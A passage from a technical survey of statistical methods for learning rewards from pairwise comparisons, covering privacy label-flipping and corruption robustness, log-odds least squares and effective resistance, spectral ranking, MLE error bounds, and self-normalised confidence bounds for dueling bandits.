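| Flipping, then corruption | $c(\varepsilon)$ | 4.1 | $\sqrt{\alpha\,c(\varepsilon)}$ | 0.64 |
| Corruption, then a trusted analyst | $1+1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 2.4 | $\sqrt\alpha$ | 0.32 |

Corruption after flipping does more harm because the rescaling also magnifies the corrupted labels. The trusted analyst draws a policy at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the policy's squared loss increases. The bounded loss helps here because changing one comparison can change the total loss by only a limited amount. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that drawing from this distribution is computationally infeasible for large classes and offer the result as a theoretical benchmark.

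They also ran a small experiment with GPT2-large on 1,697 financial questions generated by GPT-4o, with the low-risk answer always labelled as preferred. A larger language model compared each method's answers with those of a model fine-tuned only on the preferred answers. χPO won 64.2% of comparisons and Square χPO 67.0% when corruption came before flipping, and 59.8% and 60.0% when it came after. These differences are too small to show that squared loss is better, because the test set had only about 170 prompts and the standard error of a single win rate is nearly four percentage points.

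Log loss can handle flipped labels too. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, first analyse the ordinary MLE for the flipped labels. Their bound for the MLE holds only if $\varepsilon$ exceeds the largest possible reward difference. If that difference is 5, the bound holds only when the device flips less than 0.7% of labels, which gives very little privacy.

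They then construct a corrected log loss whose expected value, averaged over the flips, is proportional to the log loss on the original labels. Its first-order condition is that of the ordinary MLE with each label replaced by its rescaled value, 2.54 or $-1.54$ at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. These are the same numbers that Square χPO uses. The corrected loss is convex for linear rewards at every positive $\varepsilon$, and the estimation error is of order

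$$\frac{c(\varepsilon)}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Chowdhury and colleagues also prove that no estimator can have an expected squared error below order $d/n + d/((e^\varepsilon-1)^2n)$ in the data-weighted norm, so their estimator is optimal up to the factor $1/\gamma$. There is therefore little reason to prefer squared loss for linear rewards and flipped labels. Square χPO's advantage is that its theory also covers nonlinear rewards and arbitrary corruption.

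### Regression theory for choices over time

The remaining argument for squared loss is convenience. Statisticians have long studied squared-error regression, and many algorithms for learning from repeated decisions use a regression method as a building block. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, use one to choose which actions to compare. In each of $T$ rounds, their learner sees a context, such as a user's search query, picks two of $K$ actions and observes which one wins.

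Their regression method predicts the result of each comparison before seeing it. Its total squared loss exceeds that of the best candidate function by at most a known amount $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$. If one candidate is correct, this bound also limits the total squared error in the predicted preferences. The learner then chooses pairs at random, balancing exploration against picking good actions, and its regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)}$. This bound becomes $\sqrt{KT\log N}$ for $N$ candidates, which is the best possible rate, and $\sqrt{KdT}$ for linear functions with $d$ parameters.

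These results do not involve $\gamma$ because the candidates predict preferences directly, with no reward or link function, and the regret is also measured in win probabilities. The approach can represent cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But it does not estimate rewards, so it cannot replace the other estimators when rewards are the goal. It also depends heavily on realizability, and Saha and Krishnamurthy present evidence that existing techniques cannot achieve the same rate without that assumption.

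The reduction also works with other losses. Saha and Krishnamurthy remark that any loss that is strongly convex in the predictions would work, and log loss is strongly convex in the predicted probability. Log loss also has a mature theory of its own. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the corresponding result, that a bound on excess log loss also bounds the total Hellinger error.

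Shi and colleagues use squared loss on probabilities when several imperfect sources judge each comparison. In each of $T$ episodes, a learner's behaviour is compared with that of a fixed reference policy, and $M$ sources, such as annotators or automatic evaluators, each give a label. A source's win probabilities may differ from the ideal ones, but the absolute differences add up to at most $\omega$ over all episodes. The reward function minimises

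$$\sum_t w_t\sum_{m=1}^M\big(y_{t,m}-\sigma(f(a_t)-f(b_t))\big)^2,$$

where $y_{t,m}$ is the label from source $m$. The weight $w_t$ is smaller when the reward functions still consistent with the data disagree strongly about comparison $t$. Few other comparisons constrain the fit there, so a biased label would do the most harm.

When the learner knows how its actions affect the environment, the regret is of order $\sqrt{T/M}+\omega$ for linear rewards, ignoring dimension and logarithmic factors. More sources reduce the noise but not the second term, because they may all share the same bias. Shi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on either term in general. If the learner also has to estimate the environment's dynamics, the regret has an additional term of order $\sqrt T$, which extra sources do not reduce because they all judge the same behaviour.

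The weights are essential. Shi and colleagues construct a problem in which an unweighted version of the method has regret of order $\omega\sqrt T$ or $T$, whichever is smaller. With 10,000 episodes, four sources and $\omega = 50$ (an average bias of only half a percentage point per episode), the rate is 100 with weights and 5,000 without, ignoring constants. Both versions use the same bounded loss, so that alone does not protect a learner that keeps using a biased fit to choose new comparisons. To set the weights, the learner needs an upper bound on $\omega$, and the guarantee fails if the true bias exceeds that bound.

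## How many comparisons each pair needs

Least squares on log odds needs a win rate for each pair, unlike maximum likelihood and squared loss on probabilities. But it has an explicit solution, which Hendrickx and colleagues use to show how the error depends on which pairs the judges compare. In their setting, each item has its own reward, so $d$ is the number of items, and judges compare each chosen pair $k$ times.

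### Log odds and the graph Laplacian

Let $F_{ij}$ be the fraction of its comparisons with $j$ that item $i$ wins, and let $z_{ij} = \log(F_{ij}/F_{ji})$. As $k$ grows, $z_{ij}$ approaches the reward difference $r_i - r_j$. The estimator minimises the sum of $(z_{ij} - r_i + r_j)^2$ over the compared pairs. Setting the derivative with respect to $r_i$ to zero gives one equation per item,

$$d_i\,r_i - \sum_{j\sim i} r_j = \sum_{j\sim i} z_{ij},$$

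where the sums run over the $d_i$ opponents of item $i$. An item's estimated reward is therefore the average, over its opponents, of the opponent's reward plus the log odds against that opponent. The matrix on the left is the graph Laplacian $L_G$, with the numbers of opponents on the diagonal and $-1$ for each compared pair. Fast solvers for such systems take time almost proportional to the number of compared pairs.

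To find the error, expand the logarithm around the true win probability $p$ of item $i$ over item $j$:

$$z_{ij} - (r_i - r_j) = \frac{F_{ij}-p}{p(1-p)} + \text{remainder}.$$

The first term is linear in the noise, with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{k\,p(1-p)}$. The remainder is quadratic in the noise, and its mean is about $(2p-1)/(2k\,p(1-p))$. At $p = 0.9$ and $k = 100$, the first term has standard deviation 0.33 and the remainder averages about 0.04. With 400 comparisons these fall to 0.17 and 0.01, so the remainder shrinks faster. The remainder's mean is positive for the favourite, so log odds exaggerate reward differences on average.

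### Resistance between items

The estimate of $r_i - r_j$ is a weighted sum of the log odds of all compared pairs. To find the weights, we can treat each compared pair as a one-ohm resistor in a network where one ampere enters at item $i$ and leaves at item $j$. Each pair's weight is the current through its resistor. If judges compare all three pairs among A, B and C, two thirds of the current from A to C flows directly and one third goes through B. The estimate of $r_A - r_C$ therefore gives the direct log odds a weight of 2/3 and the sum of the log odds of A over B and B over C a weight of 1/3.

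The squared currents add up to the effective resistance $\Omega_{ij}$, the resistance of a single resistor that could replace the whole network between $i$ and $j$. If each log odds has variance $s^2$, the estimated difference therefore has variance $s^2\,\Omega_{ij}$. Resistances add for resistors in series, and the reciprocals of the resistances add for resistors in parallel.

A chain of $d$ items has only one route between its ends, so the resistance between them is $d-1$, the largest in the chain. Least squares adds the $d-1$ log odds along that route. In a star, where judges compare every other item with one central item, no resistance exceeds 2. The table covers 9,900 comparisons divided among 100 equally good items, for which each log odds has variance $4/k$ in large samples.

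| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | $k$ | Largest resistance | Largest standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 99 | 100 | 99 | 1.99 |
| Star | 99 | 100 | 2 | 0.28 |
| All pairs | 4,950 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The last row gives the best accuracy in theory, but log-odds least squares cannot achieve it. With two comparisons per pair, one item wins both in about half of the pairs, so the estimated log odds for those pairs are infinite.

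The remainder can also be a problem on long routes. On a chain where each item beats the next 90% of the time, the remainders all have the same sign, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of pairs, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. In the estimated reward difference between the two ends, the bias exceeds the standard deviation of the noise unless $k$ is at least 1.8 times the number of pairs in the chain.

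### Upper and lower bounds

Hendrickx and colleagues measure the error by the sine of the angle between the estimated and true vectors of strengths, $w = e^{r}$. This is the relative error in the strengths after the best rescaling. Strong items dominate this measure, so if two items have strengths 100 and 1, overestimating the weaker one's reward by one unit gives an error of only 0.017.

Let $b$ be the largest ratio between two strengths, and let $\Omega_{\max}$ and $\Omega_{\text{avg}}$ be the largest and average resistance over all pairs of items. For large enough $k$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

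$$|\sin(\hat w, w)| \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{Q}{k}\Big(1+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)} ,$$

where $Q$ is either $b^2\,\Omega_{\max}$ or $b^4\,\Omega_{\text{avg}}$, whichever is smaller.

They also prove a minimax lower bound, which is a lower bound on the worst-case error of the best possible estimator. For any comparison graph and any estimator, some set of strengths gives an expected error of at least a constant times $\sqrt{\Omega_{\text{avg}}/k}$, again for large $k$. Apart from $\delta$, the two bounds differ in their dependence on $b$ and in whether they use the largest or the average resistance. On a chain, this second difference matters little, because the average resistance, $(d+1)/3$, is more than a third of the largest.

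The difference in $b$ is more serious, since rewards that differ by 5 give $b = 148$. Part of this difference comes from the proof, which, like the strong-convexity proof for the MLE, assumes worst-case noise for every label. This assumption leads to a factor of $b^2$ in the squared error, although the variance of any log odds is at most $4b/k$. They conjecture that the correct rate is $\sqrt{b\,\Omega_{\text{avg}}/k}$.

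The requirement that $k$ be large enough is also demanding. One condition is that $k$ exceeds a constant times $m\log^2(d/\delta)$, where $m$ is the largest number of compared pairs that lie on routes between any two items. For a chain of 100 items and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 5,700 comparisons per pair even if the constant is 1. In the paper's simulations on random graphs of 100 items, the error already fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt k$ at small $k$, so the condition is probably much stricter than necessary.

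### The spectral method

The earlier bound that they improve on belongs to a third estimator, the spectral method or Rank Centrality, which Negahban, Oh and Shah introduced in 2012. It imagines a walker who moves between items at random. From item $i$, the walker moves to opponent $j$ with probability proportional to the fraction of comparisons that $j$ won, and otherwise stays put. With the true win probabilities, the walker moves from $i$ to $j$ exactly as often as from $j$ to $i$ if the time spent at each item is proportional to its strength, because

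$$w_i\,\frac{w_j}{w_i+w_j} = w_j\,\frac{w_i}{w_i+w_j}.$$

The long-run share of time at each item therefore estimates its strength, and the logarithm of that share estimates its reward. The shares solve a linear system, so this estimator also has an explicit solution. It uses the win rates themselves and does not need every pair to have a mixed record.

The table shows how the bounds grow with $d$ and $b$ on three graphs, omitting logarithms and the common factor $1/\sqrt k$. A barbell consists of two groups of $d/3$ items each, joined by a chain of $d/3$ items. Every pair within each group is compared.

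| Graph | Earlier bound, spectral method | Bound for log-odds least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | $b^{5/2}d^{2}$ | $b\sqrt d$ |
| Star | $b^{5/2}\sqrt d$ | $b$ |
| Barbell | $b^{5/2}d^{7/2}$ | $b\sqrt d$ |

For 100 items, the improvement on the barbell is a factor of a million, even without counting $b$. The two bounds use slightly different error measures, but converting to the same one would add only another factor of $\sqrt b$ to the last column.

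These figures compare proven bounds, and the estimators' actual errors are much closer. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2020), in *Minimax Rate for Learning From Pairwise Comparisons in the BTL Model*, simulated both estimators on two- and three-dimensional grids and on random graphs and found almost no difference. On a three-dimensional grid, the earlier bound grows as $d^{2/3}$ while the largest resistance stays constant, so a real difference of that size would have been easy to see. Hendrickx et al. conjecture that the spectral method also achieves the best possible rate, or comes very close to it.

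The spectral method did worse in an example built to expose a weakness. Two strong items of equal strength were connected mainly through about 50 weak ones. The method's random walk rarely visits weak items, so it makes poor use of the comparisons with them, and its error in the difference between the two strong items was about ten times that of weighted least squares. The method also treats wins and losses differently. In the three-item example with win rates of 60%, 60% and 90%, reversing every result would only swap the roles of A and C, so a method that treated wins and losses alike would put B midway between them. The spectral method puts B 0.65 below A and 0.93 above C.

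### Weighting the pairs

Comparing more pairs can make unweighted least squares less accurate, because log odds are much noisier for pairs where one item nearly always wins. Suppose judges compare two equally good items $k$ times, then compare each of them $k$ times with an item whose reward is lower by 5. The variance of the estimated difference between the two good items rises from $4/k$ to $35/k$, because a third of the estimate's weight now goes to the indirect comparison, which combines two very noisy log odds. With weights inversely proportional to the variances, it would fall slightly, to $3.95/k$. Under that weighting, extra comparisons never increase the variance, just as adding a resistor never increases the resistance between two points of a network.

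The 2020 paper by Hendrickx and colleagues adds such weights, estimated from the observed win rates as $F_{ij}F_{ji}$, and the estimator remains fast to compute. The paper's printed objective divides each squared residual by the standard deviation, but its explicit solution corresponds to dividing by the variance, which is correct. In its simulations, with strengths between 1 and 20, weighting usually reduced the error by only a few percent.

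They also aim to close the gap between the upper and lower bounds. For large $k$, they state that the best possible expected value of $\sin^2(\hat w, w)$ is, up to an absolute constant,

$$\frac{1}{k}\,\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(L_\gamma^\dagger)}{\|w\|^2},$$

where $L_\gamma$ is the Laplacian with weight $1/(w_i+w_j)^2$ on each compared pair. The lower bound covers even an estimator that already knows the strengths approximately. When all strengths are equal, the expression is proportional to $\Omega_{\text{avg}}/k$, in agreement with the 2019 result.

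But the printed lower bound cannot be right for very unequal strengths. With two items, of strengths 1 and 100, the expected squared error of the log-odds estimate is about $0.010/k$ for large $k$, while the formula gives $0.51/k$. The discrepancy grows in proportion to the ratio of the strengths, so no absolute constant can correct for it. The proof outline instead uses the Laplacian with weights $p(1-p)$, with each row and column divided by the item's strength. Replacing $L_\gamma$ with this matrix gives the correct value for two items, so the mistake is probably in the definition of the weights.

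### Perfect records and smoothing

All these results assume that $k$ is large. If an item wins each comparison with probability 0.9, it wins the first five with probability $0.9^5 = 0.59$, and the estimated log odds are then infinite. With 99 such pairs, each pair needs 72 comparisons for a 95% chance that both items in every pair win at least once. Chen (2023) concludes in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* that weighted and unweighted least squares both fail on sparse data, in practice as well as in theory.

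The usual fix is to smooth the win rates. The 2020 algorithm of Hendrickx and colleagues replaces a win rate of 0 with $1/(2k)$ and a win rate of 1 with $1 - 1/(2k)$. They argue that for large $k$ these win rates are so rare that the choice of replacement hardly matters. For small $k$, the choice strongly affects the estimate, because a win rate of 1 always becomes log odds of $\log(2k-1)$. At $k = 5$ this is 2.20, whether the true difference is 2 or 10.

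Another common fix adds half a win to each side of every record, even when neither side won every comparison. The table gives the average estimated log odds under both rules for a true win probability of 0.9, which corresponds to log odds of 2.20.

| $k$ | Chance of a perfect record | Average, perfect records adjusted | Average, half a win added to both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.88 |
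| 5 | 0.59 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 2.37 | 2.18 |

With a single comparison per pair, the first rule turns both a win and a loss into a win rate of one half, so it estimates every reward as equal regardless of the data. At $k = 20$ it overestimates the difference in reward, because most records are not perfect and their log odds still exaggerate that difference. Adding half a win to both sides does much better at $k = 20$ because it cancels the leading term of the exaggeration.

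Comparing more pairs does not remove the bias from smoothing. If judges compare every pair of closely matched items twice, the first rule gives estimated differences that average 55% of the true ones, however many items there are. This shrinkage does not change the order of the items. Along a chain, the biases add up. With ten items, $k = 5$ and 90% win rates between neighbours, the estimated difference between the ends averages 16.0 instead of 19.8.

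### Maximum likelihood with few comparisons per pair

Maximum likelihood needs no smoothing in the all-pairs design with $k = 2$, even though many pairs have 2–0 records, because each item takes part in 198 comparisons. But in a chain or a star, the MLE matches every pair's win rate exactly, so one perfect record makes it infinite too. Its advantage on sparse data depends on having several paths between items.

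Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, give a condition that you can check before collecting data if you roughly know the rewards. Let $I$ be the Fisher information per comparison and $\lambda_2(I)$ its smallest non-zero eigenvalue, which is small if few comparisons link two parts of the graph or if the comparisons linking them have nearly certain answers. If $\lambda_2(I) \ge 2\log(d)/n$, where $n$ is the total number of comparisons, the probability that the MLE is not finite is at most $2/\sqrt d$.

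For 100 equally good items, one comparison of every pair is enough to meet the condition. The star needs 37 comparisons per pair and the chain about 37,000. With $k = 15$ comparisons per pair, the star and the chain each have less than a 1% chance of a perfect record, so the condition is reasonable for well-connected graphs and far too strict for the chain. The guarantee is also rather weak, since it allows a failure probability of 0.2 for 100 items.

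### Four ways to measure the error of the MLE

Shah and colleagues bound the squared error in the data-weighted norm (also called the Laplacian norm) by a multiple of $d/n$. The bound doesn't depend on the comparison graph because, in the corresponding circuit, the resistances between directly connected items always add up to $d-1$. For $m$ compared pairs of equally good items, the average squared error over those pairs is therefore about $(4/k)(d-1)/m = 4(d-1)/n$ in large samples.

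They prove that no estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. According to their abstract, Shah and colleagues find the same scaling for graded answers, so asking only which item is better worsens the rate by a constant factor. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) had already analysed both kinds of answers in this norm. Their upper bound is for an MLE restricted to rewards between $-B$ and $B$, with $B$ known. The proof uses strong convexity, which introduces a factor that grows as $e^{4B}$.

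For ordinary distance, the bound of Shah and colleagues has an extra eigenvalue factor that treats every direction as if it were measured as badly as the worst one. On a chain of 100 items, that bound exceeds the true scaling by a factor of about 60. The resistance bounds of Hendrickx and colleagues are therefore sharper for ordinary distance, while the bound of Shah and colleagues is sharper in the data-weighted norm, as Bong and Rinaldo point out.

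Bong and Rinaldo do not need to know $B$. The log-likelihood flattens out far from the true rewards, so they first shrink each item's error $x$ to $\sqrt{|x|+1}-1$, keeping its sign. An error of 0.1 becomes 0.049, and an error of 8 becomes 2. They then bound the size of the shrunken errors, weighting each direction by its Fisher information. Their bound for the MLE depends on the reward differences between compared items, not on the full range of rewards.

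This helps a great deal when judges mostly compare items of similar quality. Suppose rewards are evenly spaced from $-2.5$ to $2.5$ and judges compare only items within a tenth of the ranking of each other. The range of rewards then contributes a factor of about $e^{1} = 2.7$ to the new bound on squared error, compared with $e^{10} = 22{,}000$ in the bound of Shah and colleagues. In simulations with 100 items and five comparisons per pair, the new bound followed the growth of the actual error much more closely. However, the new bound requires a stricter condition on $\lambda_2(I)$, and that condition also depends on the largest number of comparisons for any item.

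Neither norm gives the error for a particular pair of items. *$\ell_{\infty}$-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo, 2021) bounds the largest error over all items. The bound depends on the smallest non-zero Laplacian eigenvalue and the ratio between the largest and smallest numbers of comparisons per item. This ratio is 99 for a star with 100 items, even though the star is a good design.

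Chen instead bounds the error in every reward difference separately. Give each compared pair a conductance (the reciprocal of resistance) of $k\,p(1-p)$, so that nearly certain comparisons conduct poorly. The effective resistance in this network is the Cramér–Rao lower bound on the variance of the reward difference. With enough comparisons, the error of the MLE is at most of order

$$\sqrt{b_E\,\Omega^*_{ij}},$$

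ignoring logarithms and residual terms, where $\Omega^*_{ij}$ is the resistance in the new network and $b_E$ is the largest ratio of strengths within a compared pair. The range over all items can be as large as one likes.

Judges can therefore compare only nearby items with little loss of accuracy. If 10,000 items stand in a line and judges compare each with the 100 nearest on either side, they cover only 2% of all pairs. For equally good items, the standard error of the estimated difference between the two end items is a little over twice that between neighbours in the middle. If judges compared only adjacent items, the ratio would be 100.

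Chen's theorem also needs a compatibility condition on the graph that can be hard to check. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, replace it with a condition on one eigenvalue. Let $\lambda_2$ be the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Laplacian of Chen's network, and let $R$ be the range of the rewards over all items. If $R$ stays bounded and $\lambda_2$ grows faster than $(\log d)^2$, then with probability at least $1 - d^{-2}$ the MLE is finite and every error in a reward difference is at most a constant times

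$$\sqrt{e^{R}\,\Omega^*_{ij}\log d} \;+\; \frac{e^{R}(\log d)^2}{\lambda_2}.$$

The two terms correspond to the noise and the remainder in the log-odds analysis. The proof takes one Newton step from the true rewards towards the MLE. The error after that step is linear in the noise, so resistance determines its size. The remaining distance to the MLE is quadratic in the noise, and the second term bounds it using the connectivity of the whole graph. Because the likelihood has no uniform curvature, Han and colleagues first apply the argument to a modified likelihood with quadratic tails, then show that its maximum lies where the two likelihoods agree.

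This result requires no minimum number of comparisons per pair, so judges can compare each pair just once if enough pairs are compared. For random graphs on $d$ items in which each pair has its own probability of being compared, it is enough for $d$ times the smallest probability to grow faster than $(\log d)^2$. A random graph in which every pair has the same probability needs about $\log d$ opponents per item just to be connected. For 10,000 items, $\log d$ is 9.2 and $(\log d)^2$ is 85.

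On graphs with a bottleneck, the second term makes the bound useless. For the chain in the first table, that term is about 860 even with all constants set to 1, while the actual standard error between the ends is about 2. When every pair is compared twice, both terms are about 0.4.

| Result | Error measured | Graph quantity | Range of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrickx and colleagues, 2019, least squares | Relative error of all strengths | Largest or average resistance | Bounded over all items |
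| Shah and colleagues, MLE | Data-weighted norm | None, if the graph is connected | Known limit for all items |
| Bong and Rinaldo, MLE | Information-weighted norm of shrunken errors | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Fisher information, largest number of comparisons per item | No fixed limit; differences within compared pairs matter |
| Chen, MLE | Each reward difference | Resistance, plus a compatibility condition | Bounded within compared pairs only |
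| Han and colleagues, MLE | Each reward difference | Resistance and smallest non-zero eigenvalue | Bounded over all items |

### When the MLE is biased too

The second term in the bound of Han and colleagues is not just a weakness of the proof. They give an example with two main items, whose rewards are $\log 2$ and $-\log 2$, and $N$ other items with reward 0. Judges compare each main item $k$ times with each of the others but never compare the two main items directly. The error of the MLE in the difference between the main items is approximately

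$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{Nk}}\,Z + \frac{3}{4k},$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. Increasing $N$ reduces the noise but not the bias, because each new opponent brings another unknown reward, which the MLE has to estimate from only $2k$ comparisons. With 10,000 opponents and $k = 100$, the noise has standard deviation 0.003 and the bias is 0.0075, so a standard 95% confidence interval would usually miss the true difference.

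Least squares on unsmoothed log odds has the same noise in this design but twice the bias, $3/(2k)$, because the remainders for the two main items have opposite signs, so they add in the difference. Adding half a win to both sides of every record reduces that bias to order $1/k^2$. Smoothed least squares is therefore more accurate than maximum likelihood when $k$ is moderately large and there are very many opponents.

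## Pairs chosen from earlier answers: dueling bandits

Most of the error bounds so far assume that nobody chooses a pair on the basis of earlier answers. A learner can often save comparisons by doing exactly that, for instance by dropping options that keep losing. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options $a_t$ and $b_t$ in each of $T$ rounds and sees only which one wins. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, define its regret as

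$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^T\Big(r(a_t^*) - \frac{r(a_t)+r(b_t)}{2}\Big),$$

where $a_t^*$ is the best option available in round $t$. Regret is zero only if both options are as good as the best one. But comparing the best option with itself gives no information, because the feature difference is then zero, so the learner has to keep the two options good and still different enough to learn from.

### Past noise in the choice of pairs

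Suppose a learner compares a new option with an equally good reference option. If the new option loses the first comparison, the learner never tries it again. If it wins, the learner compares the two 99 more times. The new option's final win rate averages about 25%, although its true win probability is 50%, because the learner stops after an initial loss and never collects the comparisons that would correct it.

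The same dependence invalidates the fixed-design proof for least squares. That proof rescales the noise sum $\sum_i\varepsilon_i x_i$ by a matrix built from all the feature differences and treats the result as a weighted sum of independent errors with fixed weights. Here the later feature differences depend on the earlier errors, so the weights are random and correlated with the noise. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) reports that several earlier papers made mistakes by overlooking this.

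The learner chooses $x_t$ before seeing the answer in round $t$, so the error $\varepsilon_t$ still has mean zero given everything that happened before. The running sum $S_t = \sum_{i\le t}\varepsilon_i x_i$ is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value.

### The self-normalised bound

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues turn this fact into a bound that holds for any selection rule. Assume that, given the past, each error is sub-Gaussian with scale $s$. To keep the formulas short, also assume that feature differences have length at most 1. For some $\lambda > 0$, let

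$$V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{i\le t} x_i x_i^\top .$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $t$ at once,

$$\|S_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}^2 \;\le\; 2s^2\log\frac{\det(V_t)^{1/2}}{\lambda^{d/2}\,\delta} \;\le\; s^2\Big(d\log\big(1+\tfrac{t}{\lambda d}\big)+2\log\tfrac1\delta\Big).$$

The bound is called self-normalised because the matrix that measures the noise is built from the learner's choices. In the example with the new option, a learner that stops after one loss has a small $V_t$, so the bound allows a large error in the estimate.

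The proof starts with a fixed vector $v$ and the quantity

$$M_t(v) = \exp\Big(\frac{v^\top S_t}{s} - \frac12\sum_{i\le t}(v^\top x_i)^2\Big).$$

Each round multiplies it by a factor whose mean, given the past, is at most 1, so $M_t(v)$ also has mean at most 1. This needs no assumption about how the learner picks $x_i$. The next step averages $M_t(v)$ over a normal distribution for $v$ with covariance $I/\lambda$. The integral has an explicit value,

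$$\Big(\frac{\lambda^d}{\det V_t}\Big)^{1/2}\exp\Big(\frac{\|S_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}^2}{2s^2}\Big),$$

and its mean is still at most 1. By Markov's inequality it exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$, and taking logarithms gives the bound. To cover all rounds together, one applies the argument at the first round in which the bound fails, if there is one. The average over $v$ does the job of the finite set of directions in the fixed-design proof.

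For least squares with a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$, the explicit formula now gives a confidence set in one line. The estimate satisfies

$$\hat\theta_t-\theta^* = V_t^{-1}S_t - \lambda V_t^{-1}\theta^*, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\hat\theta_t-\theta^*\|_{V_t} \le \|S_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}+\sqrt\lambda\,B,$$

where $B$ limits the length of $\theta^*$. The truth therefore lies in an ellipsoid around the estimate in every round.

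Letting the choice of pairs depend on earlier answers increases the error bound modestly. With 100 parameters, 10,000 comparisons, $s = \lambda = 1$ and 95% confidence, the sharp fixed-design bound on the typical error was 0.12. The adaptive bound is 0.22, plus $0.01B$ for the penalty. An older martingale bound by Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis gives about 23 for the same numbers. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), an earlier version of the work by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, notes that the factor $\log t$ cannot be removed, so some of the increase is unavoidable.

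### The extra steps for maximum likelihood

*Parametric Bandits* (Filippi, Cappé and colleagues, 2010) shows how to use the same kind of martingale bound for win-or-loss labels, without an explicit formula for the estimate. The paper studies single options with labels such as "clicked" or "not clicked", but the argument applies equally to feature differences.

It is simplest with a small penalty $\gamma\lambda\|\theta\|^2/2$ added to the total negative log-likelihood, where $\gamma$ is the minimum slope of the link. Define

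$$g_t(\theta) = \sum_{i\le t}\sigma(x_i^\top\theta)\,x_i + \gamma\lambda\theta .$$

The first-order condition of the MLE is $g_t(\hat\theta_t) = \sum_i y_i x_i$. Subtracting $g_t(\theta^*)$ from both sides leaves only noise and a penalty term:

$$g_t(\hat\theta_t)-g_t(\theta^*) = S_t-\gamma\lambda\theta^*, \qquad S_t = \sum_{i\le t}\big(y_i-\sigma(x_i^\top\theta^*)\big)x_i .$$

By the mean value theorem, the left side is also a matrix times the parameter error,

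$$g_t(\hat\theta_t)-g_t(\theta^*) = G_t\,(\hat\theta_t-\theta^*), \qquad G_t = \sum_{i\le t}\alpha_i x_i x_i^\top+\gamma\lambda I,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the average slope of the link between the true and the estimated reward difference in comparison $i$. Nobody can compute $G_t$, since it depends on $\theta^*$. But every $\alpha_i$ is at least $\gamma$, so $G_t$ is at least $\gamma V_t$ in every direction, and this is enough to conclude

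$$\|\hat\theta_t-\theta^*\|_{V_t} \;\le\; \frac1\gamma\|S_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}+\sqrt\lambda\,B .$$

The self-normalised bound applies to $S_t$ with $s = 1/2$. Apart from the noise scale, the only difference from least squares is the factor $1/\gamma$, which is the curvature constant $\kappa$. If reward differences can reach 5, the bound for the earlier example with 100 parameters and 10,000 comparisons is 16. The fixed-design proof by strong convexity gave 18, because its Taylor expansion loses a factor of 2 and the gradient argument does not.

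The slope is at least $\gamma$ only for parameters within the assumed limits, and the MLE can lie outside them. When it does, Filippi and colleagues replace it with the $\theta$ within the limits whose $g_t(\theta)$ is closest to $g_t(\hat\theta_t)$. By the triangle inequality, this at most doubles the noise part of the bound. Finding that $\theta$ is a hard optimisation problem, but in their experiments the MLE never fell outside the limits.

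Filippi and colleagues published before the self-normalised bound appeared, and the older bound they relied on made their confidence widths far too large in practice. They replaced the theoretical width with one based on the large-sample distribution of the MLE. For 11 features, 10,000 rounds and reward differences of up to 5, the theoretical width is at least 270 times the tuned one. Even the tuned width is twice what the argument requires for the logistic link, because their variance formula contains the slope of the link where the standard calculation gives the slope squared. On a forest-cover dataset with 32 options, the tuned algorithm had much lower regret than two simpler methods, one of which ignored the features. This result supports the estimator and the tuning, but the experiment did not test the theoretical width.

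Maximum likelihood also takes more computation to update. Least squares can incorporate a new comparison with a small correction to $V_t^{-1}$, while the MLE requires a new optimization over all the data. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues reduce this computation by refitting only when $\det V_t$ has doubled. With ten features and a million rounds, this means at most 166 refits, and the main term of the regret bound grows by a factor of only 1.4. They proved this for least squares, but the argument uses only the matrix $V_t$, so it also applies to the MLE.

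### Starting with random pairs

*Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (Li, Lu and Zhou, 2017) uses an initial phase of random sampling instead of projecting the estimate. If the phase is long enough, the MLE is within distance 1 of $\theta^*$ with high probability, so one needs the minimum slope only over parameters within that distance.

The required length of the random phase depends on the smallest eigenvalue of $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, which measures how well the random pairs cover the direction they cover least. By the same gradient argument, the estimate stays within distance 1 if this eigenvalue is at least $\|S_t\|^2/\gamma^2$, where the norm of the noise $S_t$ is weighted by the inverse of $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$. This threshold is of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\gamma^2$ at the end of the random phase.

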